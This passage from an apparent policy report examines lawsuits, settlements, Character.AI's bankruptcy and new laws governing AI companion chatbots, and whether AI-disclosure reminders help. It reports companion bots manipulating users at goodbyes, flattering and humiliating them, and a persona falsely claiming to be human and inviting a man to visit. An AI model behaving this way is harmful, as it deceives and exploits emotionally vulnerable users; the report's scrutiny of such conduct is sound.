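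The free-speech argument also has established limits. In 2011, the Supreme Court protected hateful picketing near a soldier's funeral largely because the signs addressed public issues, which private messages about a user's body or marriage rarely do. The First Amendment does not protect false claims made to sell something. A company that profits when its character insists on being a real woman therefore has a weaker free-speech defense than one whose character is only cruel.

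Reactions to the order were predictably divided. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, from a free speech organisation, calls Conway's analysis "cursory". Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* (2025) finds the free-speech discussion "weird" and stresses the qualifier "at this stage". The Tech Justice Law Project, whose lawyers helped to represent Garcia, called the decision "truly historic" and predicted that companies would find the free-speech defence harder to use. Both sides may be overstating the order's importance. One trial judge's preliminary ruling doesn't bind other judges, and even a court that accepts chatbot text as speech could let a family sue over a missing age check, because leaving out an age check doesn't express anything.

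### Settlement, bankruptcy and the states

No higher court reviewed Conway's reasoning. On 7 January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and other families, including the family of a second teenager who had died by suicide, according to the timeline in Law360's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*. The court dismissed the case, and JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the parties had 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case. In February lawyers were still arguing over their share. The parties did not publish the financial terms. The settlement compensated the families but did not establish whether the chatbot's words had caused any harm.

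On 12 October 2026 Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a company keep operating under court supervision while it reorganises or sells itself. The company's chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. Lawsuits were therefore part of the explanation, but so were the high costs of running the service.

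A bankruptcy filing normally halts private lawsuits against the company, though not a state's action to enforce its consumer laws. The *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) says the company wants to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims. If the court agrees, the buyer gets the app without the old liabilities, and injured users compete with other creditors for the proceeds. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) names Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the winning bidder for the app, at just over $32 million. Disney will pay $20 million for a licence to some of the technology and certain other assets. Adult users would keep their characters and chat histories, but the accounts of under-18s would not transfer. The court has scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December.

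States have also started suing chatbot companies. The Kentucky Attorney General is suing Character.AI and its two founders over what the complaint calls unfair, deceptive and dangerous practices. In May 2026, Pennsylvania sued Character.AI over characters that presented themselves as licensed medical professionals, including psychiatrists. On 1 June, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, according to *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026). The state alleges that ChatGPT contributed to mass shootings and drove users to suicide, and it seeks to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable.

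A state that sues over a deceptive practice usually doesn't have to prove that a chat caused a particular death, the weakest point in families' cases. It can focus on what the company told the public and what its characters claimed to be. But a win might bring penalties and new safeguards without establishing whether the messages injured anyone.

Stan counted more than 20 lawsuits pending against OpenAI in June and reports that courts have rejected attempts to defend chatbots with Section 230. This federal law protects websites from liability for what their users post, so it is hard to apply when the company's own model writes the text. In November 2026, a North Carolina couple's case against Google reached federal court in California. They allege that Google's Gemini chatbot, on a school laptop, led their 13-year-old daughter into a "life-threatening obsession", according to Law360's *Google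 Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot*.

No court in these cases has yet found a company liable for emotional harm caused by its chatbot. Companies have paid to settle, and judges have let claims proceed, but neither is a ruling that the chatbot's words caused the harm.

### What the new laws forbid and require

Legislators don't have to wait for a death or prove what caused it. The table compares the main laws that apply to companions.

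| Law | Status in December 2026 | Reminder that the companion is AI | Other main rules | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York's AI companion law | In force since November 2025 | At the start of a conversation (at most once a day) and every three hours, for all users | A protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and self-harm and referring users to crisis services | State attorney general, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day |
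| California's SB 243 | In force since January 2026 | For anyone whom the chatbot could mislead into thinking it human; for known minors, every three hours with advice to take a break | A published protocol against suicide content, with crisis referrals; measures against sexual images and sexual suggestions for known minors | Injured users can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
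| Washington's HB 2225 | Takes effect in January 2027 | At the start and every three hours; every hour for minors | A self-harm protocol; a ban on manipulative techniques that keep minors engaged | Consumer protection law, including private lawsuits |
| China's measures on human-like AI services | In force since July 2026 | At the start, and after two hours of continuous use | Bans on emotional manipulation and verbal abuse; protections for minors | Government regulators |
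| EU AI Act | Manipulation ban since February 2025; disclosure duty since August 2026 | At the start, unless it is obvious | A ban on manipulative or deceptive AI that causes significant harm | Fines for banned practices of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |

New York and California regulate what a companion claims to be and how it responds to suicidal users. Neither has a general rule against humiliating an adult, begging him to stay or falsely declaring love. Under either state's law, a companion that had given the required notices could tell a man that it's easy to see why his wife stopped listening to him. Part of the reason is constitutional, since American courts are fairly tolerant of laws that make businesses disclose plain facts but hostile to laws that ban speech because of its content.

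Unlike New York's law, California's lets injured users sue, but they must show that the violation injured them. If a company fails to display a reminder and its companion then insults a user, she would have to argue that the reminder would have left her better off, which may be difficult. From July 2027, companies must also report to the state each year how often they referred users to crisis services, but those figures will not show whether the referrals helped.

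Washington goes further for minors. Its law targets techniques such as simulating loneliness, guilt or abandonment when a child wants to end a conversation, which describes the plea "I exist solely for you" almost exactly. It also targets encouraging the child to withdraw from family and friends. Adults get no equivalent protection, although every participant in the farewell experiments was an adult. Illinois took a narrower approach in 2025 and banned the use of AI to provide therapy, with fines of up to $10,000. The ban does not cover chatbots that present themselves as romantic partners rather than therapists.

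China's rules come closest to regulating unkindness itself. The draft its internet regulator published in December 2025 prohibited verbal violence and emotional manipulation that damage users' dignity or mental health, as well as false promises that seriously affect their behaviour. It also required companies to let users leave when they asked to. These rules would cover more of the harms in this report than any American law does. Defenders of free speech worry about rules like these because they give officials broad discretion over private conversations, and in China the same regulator censors political speech.

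The European ban covers only systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The techniques must appreciably impair a person's ability to make an informed decision, lead to a decision the person would not otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The law covers techniques with either this objective or this effect, so a regulator need not prove that the company wanted to hurt anyone. A separate ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. Jessie's "one more thing" would almost certainly be legal, since 82 extra seconds of chatting is not a significant harm. A persona that insisted it was real and invited a cognitively impaired man to visit would be much more likely to be banned.

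Italy's data protection authority used data protection law to issue an order against Replika in 2023 and to fine its developer, Luka, €5 million in 2025. It found that Luka had not identified a proper legal basis for using people's data, had not informed them adequately and had lacked effective age checks. The authority's early concerns included emotionally vulnerable users, but none of these violations involved harmful messages, so Luka could have complied fully without changing Replika's replies to adults.

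### Whether reminders help

Every law in the table includes reminders. They make the most sense against harm that begins with a false belief, such as a user thinking that a real woman is waiting for him. Labels can also weaken closeness, as the experiment by Kleinert and colleagues found. Yidan Yin and colleagues reported in 2024 that people felt less heard when a reply carried an AI label. A person who feels slightly less close might also become slightly less dependent.

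The same finding counts against reminders, however, because feeling heard seems to relieve loneliness, and a label that reduces attachment may reduce comfort too. The public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and the communication researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo argued in 2026 that mandatory reminders could distress people who already know they are talking to a program. Telling an isolated person that her only confidant is not human may remind her that she has nobody else. Their argument is plausible, but without a trial it can't show how many users would react this way.

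Some people also confide in a program because it is not a person. In a 2014 experiment, Gale Lucas and colleagues had 239 adults talk to an animated interviewer. Those who believed a computer controlled it were less afraid of revealing things about themselves than those who believed a person did. For users like these, a reminder that the companion is not human might make it feel safer and lead them to disclose more.

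There is little reason to expect reminders that a chatbot is an AI to work against other harms, because people have been affected even when they already knew this kind of fact. Flattery changed people's judgement of a quarrel as much when they thought an AI had written the flattery as when they thought a person had. Players minded being excluded by figures they knew a computer controlled. Ms. A understood language models and still became delusional.

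The timing is also a problem. Character.AI's chief executive put average use at 80 minutes a day, so a typical user would never reach a notice that appears after three hours of continuous chat. The notice would also come too late for the manipulative goodbyes in the farewell audit, which came after four exchanges. Heavy users would see the notice but might ignore it. Michael Auer and Mark Griffiths studied an online casino that showed slot-machine players a pop-up after 1,000 games in a row. With a plain message, fewer than 1% of the sessions that reached the pop-up ended there. With a message that added advice and noted how few people play that long, about 1.4% did. The comparison is loose, because gamblers have money at stake while companion users have a relationship, but it suggests that the wording matters and that even a better message stops few people.

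Warnings meant to protect users can also protect companies in court. In 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in a defamation case over an accusation that ChatGPT had invented, partly because ChatGPT had warned its user that it could be wrong. A companion company could similarly use its reminders to support the "only words" defence, by arguing that any user who was hurt had known she was talking to an AI.

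An AI label is weakest when the companion contradicts it, as "Big sis Billie" did by claiming to be human. Showing Thongbue Wongbandue the label every three hours would still have left him to decide whether to believe it or the persona. A rule against the persona claiming to be human would have removed the conflicting claim.
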